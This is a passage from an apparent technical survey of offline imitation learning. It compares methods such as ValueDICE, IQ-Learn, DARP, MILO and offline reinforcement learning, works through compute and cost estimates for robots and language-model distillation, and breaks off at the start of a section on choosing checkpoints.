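Here (s, a) is a recorded pair, s′ is the next recorded situation, and ν(s, π) is the average score of the actions the policy π would choose in s. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later decisions.

With one demonstration and no interaction, ValueDICE clearly beat behavior cloning in its developers' tests. That was surprising, because Rajaraman and colleagues had proved that no offline method can do much better than cloning in the worst case. Li and colleagues looked for an explanation, starting with the simplest version, in which γ is 0:

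1. The quantity becomes log mean[exp ν(s, a)] − mean[ν(s, π)].
2. Suppose the commuter always turns left at a certain fork, and the policy turns right there with probability 0.1. The score for turning right appears only in the second term. The critic can raise it without limit and drive the whole quantity toward minus infinity.
3. The policy can prevent this only by always turning left, which is also the solution that behavior cloning finds by counting.
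4. A fork that is missing from the recordings appears in neither term, so every choice there is equally good.

Li and colleagues proved that when situations can be listed and γ is 0, the cloned policy is among the best solutions to ValueDICE's offline objective. They could not extend the proof to the γ of 0.99 that ValueDICE normally uses. However, they proved a stronger result for a related method, which measures the mismatch by summing absolute differences in frequency. With one recorded run of fixed length, the cloned policy is that method's only best solution.

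In their experiments, regularization explained the rest of the gap. ValueDICE with γ = 0 also beat unregularized behavior cloning, so looking ahead to later decisions was not the source of the advantage. ValueDICE's code contained a regularizer borrowed from image generation, and ValueDICE performed poorly without it. With weight decay, behavior cloning did about as well as ValueDICE.

Matching situations is much more useful with a simulator. The learner can then detect that its policy reaches the verge, where the commuter hardly ever goes, and find which steering command leads back to the lane. A fixed dataset doesn't show where the learner's policy goes or what follows a left turn of the wheel at the verge, so the learner cannot determine which action there would make its path more like the commuter's. Offline, the objective can only adjust actions in recorded situations, where behavior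 cloning already copies the recorded action.

### Benchmarks that hide compounding error

The walking tasks are nearly deterministic, so a cloned policy that starts where a recorded run started and copies its actions passes through the same situations throughout. For such tasks, Li and colleagues cite a regret bound of about S × H/N instead of S × H²/N. In the earlier example with 50 situations and 100 decisions, this reduces the estimate from 500,000 demonstrations to 5,000. In real traffic, however, a cyclist can force even a perfect copy of the commuter into a new situation.

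Many researchers make these tasks harder by subsampling, for example by keeping only every 20th pair of each run. This removes most of the situations on the demonstrator's path, so the cloned policy has to generalize to situations missing from its training data. Li and colleagues say this is why behavior cloning scored so badly in the original GAIL experiments. Subsampling also hurt ValueDICE, which failed with ten subsampled runs even when it could interact with the environment, while an older method related to GAIL still worked. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to instability in how ValueDICE trains its critic.

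A published ranking of training methods can therefore reverse depending on whether the researchers kept whole runs or subsampled them. A developer whose logger stores every decision should give little weight to results from subsampled data. Li and colleagues recommend benchmarks with random outcomes and varied starting positions.

### Penalties that use the network's spare freedom

When actions come from a short list, a policy network usually gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

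π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Behavior cloning does not determine the overall level of the scores in a situation, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Three offline methods give a meaning to this level, defined as V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b), where Q(s, b) is the score of action b in situation s.

**Energy-based distribution matching (EDM)** treats V(s) as a measure of how often the demonstrator visits s. Jarrett and colleagues minimize

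log loss + mean of V over artificial situations − mean of V over recorded situations

At each training step, EDM draws a batch of recorded pairs and generates a batch of artificial situations. It starts from random points or earlier artificial situations and moves them in small, noisy steps toward higher V. The update then lowers the log loss, raises V for the recorded situations and lowers V for the artificial ones. The network must learn which situations are typical as well as which actions are right, and features that help with one may help with the other.

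**IQ-Learn** treats the scores as values. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *IQ-Learn*, and its offline version minimizes

−mean[log π(a | s)] + (1/4α) × mean[(Q(s, a) − γ × V(s′))²]

The first term is the log loss again. The difference in the second term is the reward that the scores imply for the recorded action, and α sets how strongly training pushes that reward toward zero. Each update needs only recorded pairs and the situations that followed, so one network replaces ValueDICE's policy and critic. The second term also links consecutive decisions, which behavior cloning treats separately.

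**AVRIL** learns a distribution over possible rewards together with a policy. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) developed it in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for settings such as medicine, where people want to know what a demonstrator was trying to achieve. Infinitely many rewards can explain the same behavior, so one network gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation, and another gives the scores Q. Both train together to maximize

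Σ log π(a | s) − distance of the reward distribution from a prior + λ × log q(Q(s, a) − γ × Q(s′, a′))

The prior is a starting assumption, here that rewards are near zero. The last term is large when the reward implied by the scores is likely under q, the learned reward distribution.

These methods face the same limit as ValueDICE. Suppose the situations can be listed and the demonstrator always takes the same action in each. Giving every recorded action a value of 0 and every other action a very low value brings both terms of IQ-Learn's objective practically to zero, their minimum, and produces the same policy as cloning. The same scores are optimal for AVRIL when its prior is centered on zero, and the level of EDM's scores can be shifted without changing the policy. Any gain must therefore come from how the penalty shapes a neural network that shares parameters across situations. Jarrett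 and colleagues similarly describe EDM as learning two related tasks with one network, and acknowledge that its model of situations is no longer tied to what the policy would encounter. Garg and colleagues add that Gokul Swamy and others have questioned parts of EDM's theory.

The penalties can help when demonstrations are scarce. Jarrett and colleagues tested EDM on four control tasks and games with 1 to 15 demonstrations, repeating each experiment 50 times. EDM matched or beat the other methods, with the largest gains when demonstrations were fewest. They also tested it on intensive-care records of doctors' daily decisions about ventilators and antibiotics. EDM chose the same combination as the doctors in 72.0 percent of held-out cases, compared with 70.7 percent for ValueDICE and 69.6 percent for behavior cloning. This test measured agreement with doctors, so it doesn't show that patients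 would do better under EDM.

AVRIL had the highest accuracy on these medical decisions in its own paper, but on the control tasks it sometimes needed more demonstrations than other methods. Its main benefit is the reward estimate, which a doctor can check against medical knowledge. For example, the estimated reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose sharply as blood oxygen fell. In a small grid world, the estimate was most uncertain in the squares the demonstrator seldom visited. A developer could use that uncertainty to decide where to record more data.

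IQ-Learn has the strongest published results of the three. With one demonstration, it reached the demonstrator's level on Acrobot, where a jointed arm must swing upward, and came close on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. Its well-known results on Atari games and walking robots don't apply here because they involved interaction with the environment.

The control-task comparisons show that the penalties help on sparse, subsampled data, but they are weak evidence of an advantage over regularized cloning on complete runs. Chan and van der Schaar kept only every 20th pair on CartPole and Acrobot and every fifth on a moon-landing task, and Garg and colleagues followed the same setup. Both groups also trained every method until it converged, which puts behavior cloning at a disadvantage if it overfits late in training.

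### Policies that look up similar situations

A retrieval-based policy keeps the recordings after training and consults them at every decision. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026) propose one called DARP in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Find the recorded situations most similar to the current one.
2. For each of these neighbors, give a network the recorded situation, the recorded action and the difference between that situation and the current one. The network proposes an action.
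3. Average the proposals and execute the result.

Training minimizes the squared difference between this average and the demonstrator's action. On the commute, the network would learn from small differences between mornings how steering changes with the car's position. If the car later drifts slightly beyond anything recorded, the image is new, but its difference from the nearest recorded image may resemble differences seen in training. Pfeifer and colleagues found this pattern in six rollouts where behavior cloning failed and DARP succeeded. Where the two methods diverged, the situation was rarer than 99 percent of the training data, but the difference was within the usual range. DARP can't learn a correction if the recorded runs never differ in the relevant direction.

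The experiments compared DARP with standard behavior cloning, a cloned policy trained to act similarly in neighboring situations, and a retrieval rule that copies the nearest neighbor's action.

| Task | Copy the nearest action | Behavior cloning | Cloning with smoothness penalty | DARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 712 | 2,314 | 2,794 | 3,546 |
| Ant | −306 | 2,376 | 3,869 | 4,383 |
| Walker | 419 | 2,658 | 4,371 | 4,894 |
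| HalfCheetah | −179 | 1,063 | 702 | 5,515 |

The smoothness penalty alone produced about three quarters of DARP's gain on Ant and Walker and about 40 percent on Hopper, which suggests that the standard baseline needed more regularization. On HalfCheetah the penalty reduced performance, so smoothing can't explain DARP's gain there.

DARP also did better than behavior cloning on robot arms. When both used diffusion policies, DARP screwed a leg onto a real table in 92 percent of 50 attempts, compared with 44 percent for cloning. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. On three simulated tasks with camera images, DARP succeeded 52 to 76 percent of the time and cloning 17 to 44 percent.

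These results make DARP the most promising of the methods that need only demonstrations, but they don't establish that it beats a well-tuned cloned policy. Comparing it with a baseline tuned as thoroughly as Omi and colleagues' would be a better test. DARP also needs a sensible measure of similarity, since choosing neighbors at random ruined its performance. Pfeifer and colleagues used the distance between the outputs of a pretrained network. Searching the recordings at every decision adds to the running time.

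### Using recordings from less skilled sources

The methods above lack a record of what happens away from the demonstrator's path, and auxiliary data can supply one. Cloning the demonstrations and the auxiliary data together usually fails, because the policy then copies the poor drivers along with the good one.

**MILO** uses auxiliary data to learn the dynamics. Chang, Uehara and colleagues introduced it in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*. The auxiliary recordings must include the situation that followed each action, but they need no rewards. Training has three stages:

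1. Train several networks on the auxiliary data to predict the next situation, each from a different random start.
2. For any situation and action, use the largest disagreement between their predictions as a penalty b. The networks tend to disagree where they had little data.
3. Run the policy inside the learned model and adjust it until its situations and actions resemble the demonstrator's.

The third stage solves

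minimize over π, maximize over f: mean of [f(s, a) + b(s, a)] on model runs − mean of f(s, a) on demonstrations + λ × log loss

The function f is used to detect differences between the two sets of pairs, much as GAIL's second network is. The penalty keeps the policy out of regions where the model is unreliable, and the last term is ordinary behavior cloning.

For costs of at most one point per decision, Chang and colleagues prove that with high probability

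regret ≤ 8H² × model uncertainty on the demonstrator's pairs + 2H × √(ln(2|F|/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of recorded pairs from the demonstrator, |F| is the number of candidate functions for f, and the bound fails with probability at most 2δ. The first term shrinks as auxiliary data accumulates. Once that term is small, regret grows only in proportion to H.

This requires *partial coverage*, meaning that the auxiliary data must include everything the demonstrator does, although good and bad runs can supply different pieces of it. Suppose a left turn at one junction makes up one in 1,000 of the commuter's decisions but only one in 100,000 of the neighbors'. The coverage ratio is 100. When situations can be listed, the main part of the first term grows with the square root of the quotient of this ratio and the amount of auxiliary data, so the developer would need 100 times as many recordings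 as with a ratio of 1. If no neighbor turned left there, the guarantee fails. A developer can roughly estimate coverage by measuring how much the networks disagree on the demonstrator's own pairs.

Chang and colleagues tested MILO with a million auxiliary steps per task, taken from policies that scored 25 to 66 percent as much as the demonstrator. They then replaced those policies with weaker ones. In the table, 1 is the demonstrator's score.

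| Task | Original auxiliary data | From policies about half as good | From random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Performance can drop sharply when coverage falls, and the quality of the auxiliary policy doesn't predict which tasks will be affected. The first reduction in coverage had no effect on Ant but wiped out almost all performance on HalfCheetah. To make behavior cloning struggle, Chang and colleagues used demonstrations made up of isolated pairs drawn at random from 100 runs. They note that cloning does well on these tasks with one complete run, so MILO's large advantage over cloning applies to sparse demonstrations.

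**DemoDICE** (Geon-Hyeong Kim and colleagues, 2022) reweights the auxiliary data instead of learning the dynamics. It trains a policy to match the demonstrator's situations and actions, with a penalty for departing from the auxiliary data. It first trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from auxiliary data and uses the classifier's output as a reward. It then estimates which recorded actions lead toward the demonstrator's behavior and clones the auxiliary data with larger weights on those actions.

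Reweighting can only strengthen behavior that is already in the data, so DemoDICE needs auxiliary data that includes some good behavior. If none of the neighbors ever handles the roundabout properly, reweighting their drives won't teach the policy to do so. MILO, by contrast, can in principle assemble a good run from pieces of bad ones.

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested this dependence in *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data*. On Hopper and Walker2d, they used five demonstrations, plus 1,000 random runs mixed with zero, three or five runs of the demonstrator's quality. On tasks for a simulated hand, they used 50 demonstrations, plus 1,000 weaker runs mixed with zero, 30 or 50 good ones. The scores below are averages over the three mixtures, and 100 is expert level.

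| Task | Cloning demonstrations only | Cloning everything | DemoDICE | DWBC | ROIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67 | 2 | 53 | 76 | 87 |
| Walker2d | 103 | 1 | 106 | 108 | 109 |
| Hammering a nail | 73 | 0 | 7 | 98 | 121 |
| Moving a ball | 33 | 0 | 3 | 50 | 65 |

DemoDICE did worse than a simple baseline that ignored the auxiliary data in seven of the eight tasks tested. The comparison comes from the developers of ROIDA, a competing method, so the exact size of the gap deserves some caution. It still shows that a method built to use auxiliary data can do worse than a simple baseline when most of the data is poor.

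DWBC also reweights recordings, but its classifier allows for some auxiliary pairs being as good as the demonstrator's, while DemoDICE's treats them all as bad examples. ROIDA clones the auxiliary pairs its classifier rates highly and uses the rest to learn which actions lead back to situations the demonstrator visited. With no good runs in the auxiliary data, ROIDA scored 60 at moving a ball, compared with 35 for DWBC and 33 for cloning the demonstrations alone. However, ROIDA has several weights and thresholds that are hard to set without rollouts.

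### When the recordings include rewards

If each recorded decision comes with a reward, the developer can use offline reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy with the highest total reward. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method, is closely related to IQ-Learn. Garg and colleagues point out that IQ-Learn's offline objective is the same as CQL's with every reward set to zero. Putting the recorded reward r back gives

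−mean[log π(a | s)] + c × mean[(Q(s, a) − r − γ × V(s′))²]

where c sets the balance between the terms. The first term still favors recorded actions and so keeps the policy from relying on inflated values for untried ones. The second makes each value agree with the reward received and the value of the next situation. This passes information about later results back to earlier decisions, and the cloned policy is no longer automatically the best solution.

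Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) explain in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* when this is worthwhile. The clearest case is what they call stitching. Suppose one neighbor drives quickly from the commuter's street to a bridge, then takes a slow road to the office. Another reaches the bridge from a different town and takes a fast road to the office. No recording shows the whole fast route from the commuter's street, so cloning can't produce it, even from only the best runs. Learned values can, because the second driver's run gives the bridge a high value, which raises the value of the first driver's fast route to it.

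Kumar and colleagues found that cloning good runs did about as well as offline reinforcement learning on benchmark walking tasks, because the recordings contained complete good runs. Most imitation methods failed in mazes that required stitching together pieces of different runs. An exception was cloning with the destination as an extra input, which lets a policy use pieces of runs that were heading elsewhere.

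Rewards also help when the recordings contain mistakes. Behavior cloning can learn to do what the demonstrator did, but it can't learn that a particular alternative is disastrous (learning from unsafe examples is discussed in a later section). Even with near-perfect demonstrations, offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning if the reward makes a good action easy to identify in many situations.

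Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with behavior cloning, averaging results over seven Atari games. Trained on expert demonstrations, CQL without careful tuning did no better than behavior cloning. It did clearly better with a validation procedure to prevent over- and underfitting, and it improved further when the expert data was replaced with the same amount of slightly noisy data.

Omi and colleagues improved behavior cloning by tuning it, which makes the general ranking less certain but doesn't affect the stitching argument. Recorded rewards don't remove the danger, described in the previous section, of growing errors with continuous actions. A policy trained on rewards optimizes whatever the rewards measure, so if a hospital records only the length of each stay, the policy could discharge patients too early.

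### A decision table

Regularized behavior cloning on the demonstrations alone should be the first model in every case, because it takes little computing time and provides a baseline for judging whether a more complicated method performs better.

| Data at hand | Method to try after regularized cloning | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations | DARP | A meaningful measure of similarity between situations |
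| Few or subsampled demonstrations, short list of actions | IQ-Learn or EDM | For IQ-Learn, the situation that followed each action |
| Demonstrations whose purpose the developer wants to understand | AVRIL | Consecutive decisions, and someone who can judge the estimated rewards |
| Demonstrations plus mixed recordings, some of them good | DWBC or ROIDA; DemoDICE if much of the data is good | Auxiliary behavior that overlaps with the demonstrator's |
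| Few demonstrations plus many poor recordings | MILO or ROIDA | For MILO, auxiliary data that covers the demonstrator's situations and actions |
| Recordings with rewards, including complete good runs | Cloning only the best runs, then offline reinforcement learning | Rewards that measure what the developer wants |
| Recordings with rewards, good only in parts | Offline reinforcement learning | Runs that pass through common situations, and a way to tune without rollouts |

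## Measuring computing time and total cost

Regularized behavior cloning is a sensible first model partly because of its low cost and high speed, but "cost" and "speed" can refer to four different quantities. A method can take less of the demonstrator's time but more computer time, or train slowly but act as quickly as any other.

| Measure | What to report | Easily forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's time | Hours of work per usable demonstration | Setup, failed attempts, labeling |
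| Training computation | GPU-hours and the type of GPU, or the number of arithmetic operations | Tuning runs, generating the training examples |
| Interaction time | Number of steps, elapsed hours and number of copies running at once | Resets between runs, supervision |
| Delay before each action | Milliseconds on the hardware the policy will use | The slowest decisions |

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour, so eight GPUs running for ten hours use 80 GPU-hours. More GPUs can shorten training, and many copies of a simulator can run at once, but one car can drive only one commute at a time. The commuter's time adds almost nothing to the total cost, because they would have driven to work anyway. A policy that makes ten decisions a second must choose each action within 100 milliseconds.

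Training time and the delay per action can change independently. *CoIRL-AD* (2025) adds reinforcement learning to an imitation method for driving. This doubled training time on eight GPUs from 10 to 20 hours, but the delay per action stayed at 37 milliseconds. Retrieval-based policies like DARP instead add computing time to each decision, because they search the recordings every time.

The ranking of methods can also depend on whether they are compared by number of interactions or by training time. *FOCUS* (2026) compares methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, with the demonstrator's score set to 1. The method OOPS scored 0.88 after 10 million interactions, but only 0.23 after three hours of training. Another method, ILD, scored 1.00 after three hours.

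### Comparing methods fairly

A running time is useful only when reported with the performance reached. The best comparison sets a target score and measures how long each method takes to reach it on the same hardware. It is easier to fix the time budget and compare scores. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a language model with each of three safety methods for 30 minutes on one GPU. The on-policy method left the model least vulnerable to attacks, although it took the longest to complete a full pass over the data. The paper counts the work of preparing training responses separately, and acknowledges that a claim about the time needed to reach a given quality would require results at several time budgets.

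Tuning can take far more computing time than the final training run. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 policies to study about 50 design choices in GAIL and related methods. Their main performance measure estimates what a developer could expect after trying about 13 random combinations of settings, which would require 13 training runs. The best settings also differed between human demonstrations and those generated by a program, so a developer can't rely on settings tuned on artificial data.

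A research project can use far more computing time than it takes to apply the method it studied. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) reports 12,124 GPU-hours for 132 training runs of language-model agents, or about 92 per run. Checking the models during training took an eighth of the total. A developer who already knows the right settings would need only one run, but repeating the search for them could take dozens.

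### Why some methods are slow

Behavior cloning trains only by passing repeatedly over the recordings. In *Imitation Learning via Simultaneous Optimization of Policies and Auxiliary Trajectories* (2021), the method's training time grew linearly with the size of the dataset.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward behind the demonstrator's behavior, can be much slower. The older Bayesian methods repeatedly propose a reward, solve a full planning problem to work out how someone pursuing it would act, and compare the result with the recordings. Chan and van der Schaar say that solving one planning problem takes minutes on their simple control tasks and hours on Atari games, and that the process needs thousands of solutions. At five minutes each, 2,000 solutions would take about a week. Their own method, AVRIL, needs only one training run, so they expect it to be faster by roughly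 the number of rewards the older methods would sample. They did not measure the difference because they considered the older methods too slow to include in their experiments.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit for any method with a planning problem inside a loop. If each of n rounds takes time t to solve the problem and t′ to adjust the estimate, training takes at least n × (t + t′). *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) uses this formula for its method of inferring which limits a demonstrator respected. With ten rounds, the method finished in 1 hour 16 minutes on one task, compared with 7 hours 15 minutes for a competitor based on GAIL. The paper attributes the difference partly to a different implementation of the reinforcement learning step. The formula helps predict how much longer one program will take with more rounds, but not which of several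 programs will be fastest.

Adversarial methods such as GAIL are slower than cloning because every round needs new runs and updates to two networks. Two 2021 papers timed several methods on Hopper. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* ran each method for 500,000 iterations, and *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* ran the interactive ones for a million environment steps. GMMIL, which replaces GAIL's second network with a statistical distance between the learner's behavior and the expert's, was the slowest in both.

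| Method | *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* | *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 17 seconds | 18 seconds |
| GAIL | 214 minutes | 44 minutes |
| GMMIL | 449 minutes | 59 minutes |

Cloning is so much faster that 200 tuning runs of 17 seconds each would take about a quarter as long as one 214-minute GAIL run. However, the cloned policy performed worst of all the methods tested in the study with the 17-second run, so these times don't show how long each method takes to reach the same score.

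If an iteration in one paper corresponds to a step in the other, GAIL ran about ten times faster in the second paper. Differences in code and hardware can therefore outweigh differences between methods. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) warns about this, though it reports that its own method learned fastest. Orsini and colleagues made training two to three times faster by sending eight batches of data to the processor at once, with almost no loss in sample efficiency.

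### A cost formula

The costs of getting a policy ready for use add up as follows:

total cost = N × d + G + M × c

N is the number of demonstrations and d is the cost of each. G is the cost of all training computation, including tuning. M is the number of interactions and c is the cost of each. An offline method has M = 0. Some methods reduce one cost but increase another. The ρ-estimator, for example, can make better use of imperfectly matched demonstrations but needs far more computation.

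Interaction is worth buying if it saves more than it costs. Let the subscript 1 stand for an offline method and 2 for an interactive one that reaches the same performance. The highest price worth paying for one interaction is

c = [(N₁ − N₂) × d + G₁ − G₂] / M

Sriraman and colleagues proved that N₁ can grow exponentially with the length of the run if the demonstrator makes many mistakes. The price worth paying rises with N₁.

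### A robot that stacks crates

In the crate-stacking study described earlier, 410 demonstrations would have taken about 31 hours to record by steering the robot, or 4.5 minutes each. Suppose the operator and the robot together cost $60 an hour, so each demonstration costs $4.50. Suppose behavior cloning needs 300 demonstrations to reach the target, while a GAIL-style method needs 100 demonstrations and 3 million interactions, the figure given earlier for simulated walking. Training computation costs only a few dollars with either method, so this estimate leaves it out.

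The interactive method saves 200 demonstrations, worth $900, but requires 3 million interactions, so it saves money only if each interaction costs less than $0.0003. At ten decisions a second, the interactions take 83 hours. Practice on the real robot is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than about $11 an hour, including wear and someone to put the crates back. If the developer has to try 20 combinations of settings on the robot, the limit falls to $0.54 an hour.

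In a simulator as fast as the one in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, the same training would take a little over two hours on a desktop computer and cost almost nothing. The main expense is building the simulator. $900 would pay for nine hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, which is unlikely to be enough to build realistic crates and grippers. For a single task, recording the extra demonstrations is the better choice. If one simulator could serve 20 similar tasks, it would be worth up to $18,000.

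Learning from a person's corrections takes far fewer interactions. Suppose 60 supervised runs, in which the operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, can replace the same 200 demonstrations. The supervised runs then save money if each costs less than $15, including accidents. If a run takes 4.5 minutes and costs $4.50, that leaves $10.50 for accidents. At $1,000 per repair, this would cover about one breakage in every 95 runs.

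### A language model that solves mathematics problems

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives enough detail to apply the formula to a language model. The company first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter student model on 400,000 example solutions, after which the student solved 60 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The company then compared two ways to reach 70 percent. One was fine-tuning on about 2 million examples in total. The other was on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token of the student's own solutions. The distillation used about 77,000 problems with four attempts at each, or about 308,000 attempts.

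The table gives the computation in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The teacher that scored the student's attempts was the same size as the student, but the company's figures are for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, which performed slightly worse.

| Stage | Teacher | Student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start: 400,000 examples | 8.5 | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuning on more examples | 34 | 15 | 49 |
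| On-policy distillation | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.66 |

The figures for fine-tuning on more examples are four times those for the shared start, so they appear to cover only the 1.6 million added examples. The teacher uses more than twice as much computation to write these examples as the student uses to learn from them.

Distillation takes about 30 times less compute than training on new examples if the teacher has to write them. If the examples have already been published, only the student's 15 units count and the advantage is about nine times. Thinking Machines puts that second advantage closer to 18 times in GPU-hours, because GPUs can score many tokens in parallel and counting operations overstates the time scoring takes.

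All these ratios leave out the shared start, which used seven times as many units as the distillation. For someone who starts from the untrained base model and has no examples, the total is 61.3 units with fine-tuning and 14.0 with distillation, so distillation reduces the total by a factor of about 4.4. For someone who already has examples, the factor is about 3.4. These figures depend on the company's estimate that fine-tuning would need 2 million examples, which it extrapolated from the trend in its earlier results without training on that many. If the trend leveled off, fine-tuning would need more than 2 million examples or would never reach 70 percent.

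If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, fine-tuning costs about $6,800 on newly written examples and about $2,080 on existing ones, while distillation costs about $230. Distillation therefore remains cheaper than fine-tuning on newly written examples as long as interaction adds less than 2.1 cents to the cost of each of the 308,000 attempts. If the examples already exist, the limit is 0.6 cents.

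Running software tests for 30 seconds on a machine that costs 10 cents an hour adds less than a tenth of a cent per attempt, so practice would still be affordable for a coding agent. Paying a person $30 an hour to spend one minute on each attempt would add 50 cents per attempt, or $154,000 in total. At this scale, it is worth paying for interaction with a teacher model but not with a human teacher.

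### Measured costs for language models

Distillation also took fewer measured GPU-hours than reinforcement learning. The first two rows below show the GPU-hours that the Qwen3 developers reported, as quoted by Thinking Machines. Both methods started from a model that solved 55 percent of AIME 2024 problems.

Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, measured the cost of distillation for an 8-billion-parameter student that had reached 63.7 percent after fine-tuning. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared methods on a 1.7-billion-parameter student by average score on six sets of mathematics problems. One of these methods, GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct final answers. In the paper's own method, CriticOPD, the teacher points out mistakes in a failed attempt and the student rewrites it from the last mistake.

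| Source | Method | GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 developers | Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 developers | On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | On-policy distillation | 120 | 68.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Distillation with recorded scores | 30 | 69.9% |
| *Recovering Reliable Supervision* | Reinforcement learning | about 119 | 45.4% |
| *Recovering Reliable Supervision* | On-policy distillation | about 41 | 50.1% |
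| *Recovering Reliable Supervision* | CriticOPD | 17 | 54.7% |

The 119 GPU-hours come from 120 training steps of about 890 seconds each on four GPUs. GPU-hours can be compared reliably only within a study, because the studies differ in starting models, hardware and stopping points. These differences help explain why one group used 1,800 GPU-hours for distillation and another group used 120.

Wu and colleagues cut computing time by three quarters by recording the teacher's scores once, before training. The fine-tuned student writes one solution to each problem, the teacher scores them all, and the student then trains on the stored scores. Of the 30 GPU-hours, writing the solutions took 10, scoring took 4 and training took 16. Recording the scores did not clearly improve accuracy, since the gap on AIME 2024 was 1.4 points, which is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test. The method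 also let them train a 30-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, where ordinary distillation ran out of memory because the teacher and student had to be loaded together.

The teacher has to score the student's own attempts once, so a fixed set of demonstrations isn't enough, even though the method is called offline. The method also works best when the same teacher generated the fine-tuning examples. Scoring with a different teacher lowered accuracy by 6.8 points in one test, compared with 3.7 points for ordinary distillation. A developer who starts from someone else's free dataset may therefore lose much of the benefit.

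Supervised fine-tuning is usually quicker than reinforcement learning or distillation when the examples already exist. In *SOD* (2026), which trains small language models as agents, fine-tuning on 3,000 examples took a few hours. Reinforcement learning and distillation started from the fine-tuned model and took two to three days on the same hardware. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions scored 46.7 percent, slightly above reinforcement learning and below distillation.

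The offline stage can still take more computing time. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 1,433 GPU-hours for training one model on the teacher's text and 394 for training it on its own. For another model, the offline stage took less time, at 41 GPU-hours compared with 61.

An estimate of total computing time based on a short trial run can be far too low. As the 1.7-billion-parameter student learned to write longer solutions, the time for one step of ordinary distillation rose from about 160 to 560 seconds. An estimate based on the first ten steps would have been too low by a factor of up to 3.5.

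### How much of a long trajectory to train on

When trajectories are long, a developer can save computation by training on only the first part of each. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia tested this in October 2026 on agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 59,400 trajectories from a stronger model, cutting each off after a fixed number of tokens. They gave each agent eight attempts at every task in a standard test and repeated the evaluation four times.

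| Tokens kept | Training time on four GPUs | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10.2 hours | 24 | 78 |
| 8,192 | 21.7 hours | 25 | 97 |
| 12,288 | 35.4 hours | 29 | 111 |
| 16,384 | 50.8 hours | 26 | 110 |

Raising the cutoff beyond 12,288 tokens added 15 hours of training and improved neither count. Agents trained on the shortest pieces tended to give up too early, because their recordings often ended before the teacher had recovered from an error. Those trained on the longest pieces tended to carry on too long. Their successful runs took 12.7 rounds of commands on average, compared with 10.8 at the 12,288-token cutoff, so they were also slower in use. Dang and colleagues suggest that the later parts of trajectories vary more and are harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

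They therefore tried training in two stages. They first trained the model on all trajectories up to 8,192 tokens. They then used it to calculate the probability of the next part of each longer trajectory, and trained it further, up to 16,384 tokens, on the half with the highest probabilities. This took 39.1 hours instead of 50.8 and raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 122. Keeping three quarters of the longer trajectories raised the number to 126.

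Training on the least probable half gave 120 successful attempts, almost as many as training on the most probable half, so the two-stage schedule probably accounts for most of the improvement in that comparison. The choice mattered more at other settings. For example, keeping the most probable three quarters gave 126 successes, against 114 for the least probable three quarters.

The 39.1 hours equal the sum of the two training stages, so they leave out the time needed to score the candidates. If scoring takes a third as much computation as training on the same text, it would add about six hours and halve the time saved. Finding the best cutoff by training at all four lengths would take 118 hours. It would also require running the agents on test tasks, which a developer limited to recordings can't do.

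## Choosing and testing a policy before it is used

A developer who has only recordings must choose training settings, decide when to stop training and judge whether the finished policy is good enough to use, without running any policy. There are usually many candidates, because developers save a copy of the policy (a checkpoint) at regular intervals and repeat training with different settings. Developers can compare the candidates by their prediction error on held-out demonstrations. Foster and colleagues found that this error tracked reward closely on a simulated walking task, but on robot arms, choosing by it has often led to a bad policy.

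### How far prediction error can mislead

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured the problem in simulation, where they could test every checkpoint in 50 rollouts. The table shows success rates for a cloned policy with a memory of recent situations, trained on 200 demonstrations by one skilled operator. In Square, a robot arm fits a square nut onto a rod. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer from a closed container to a bin.

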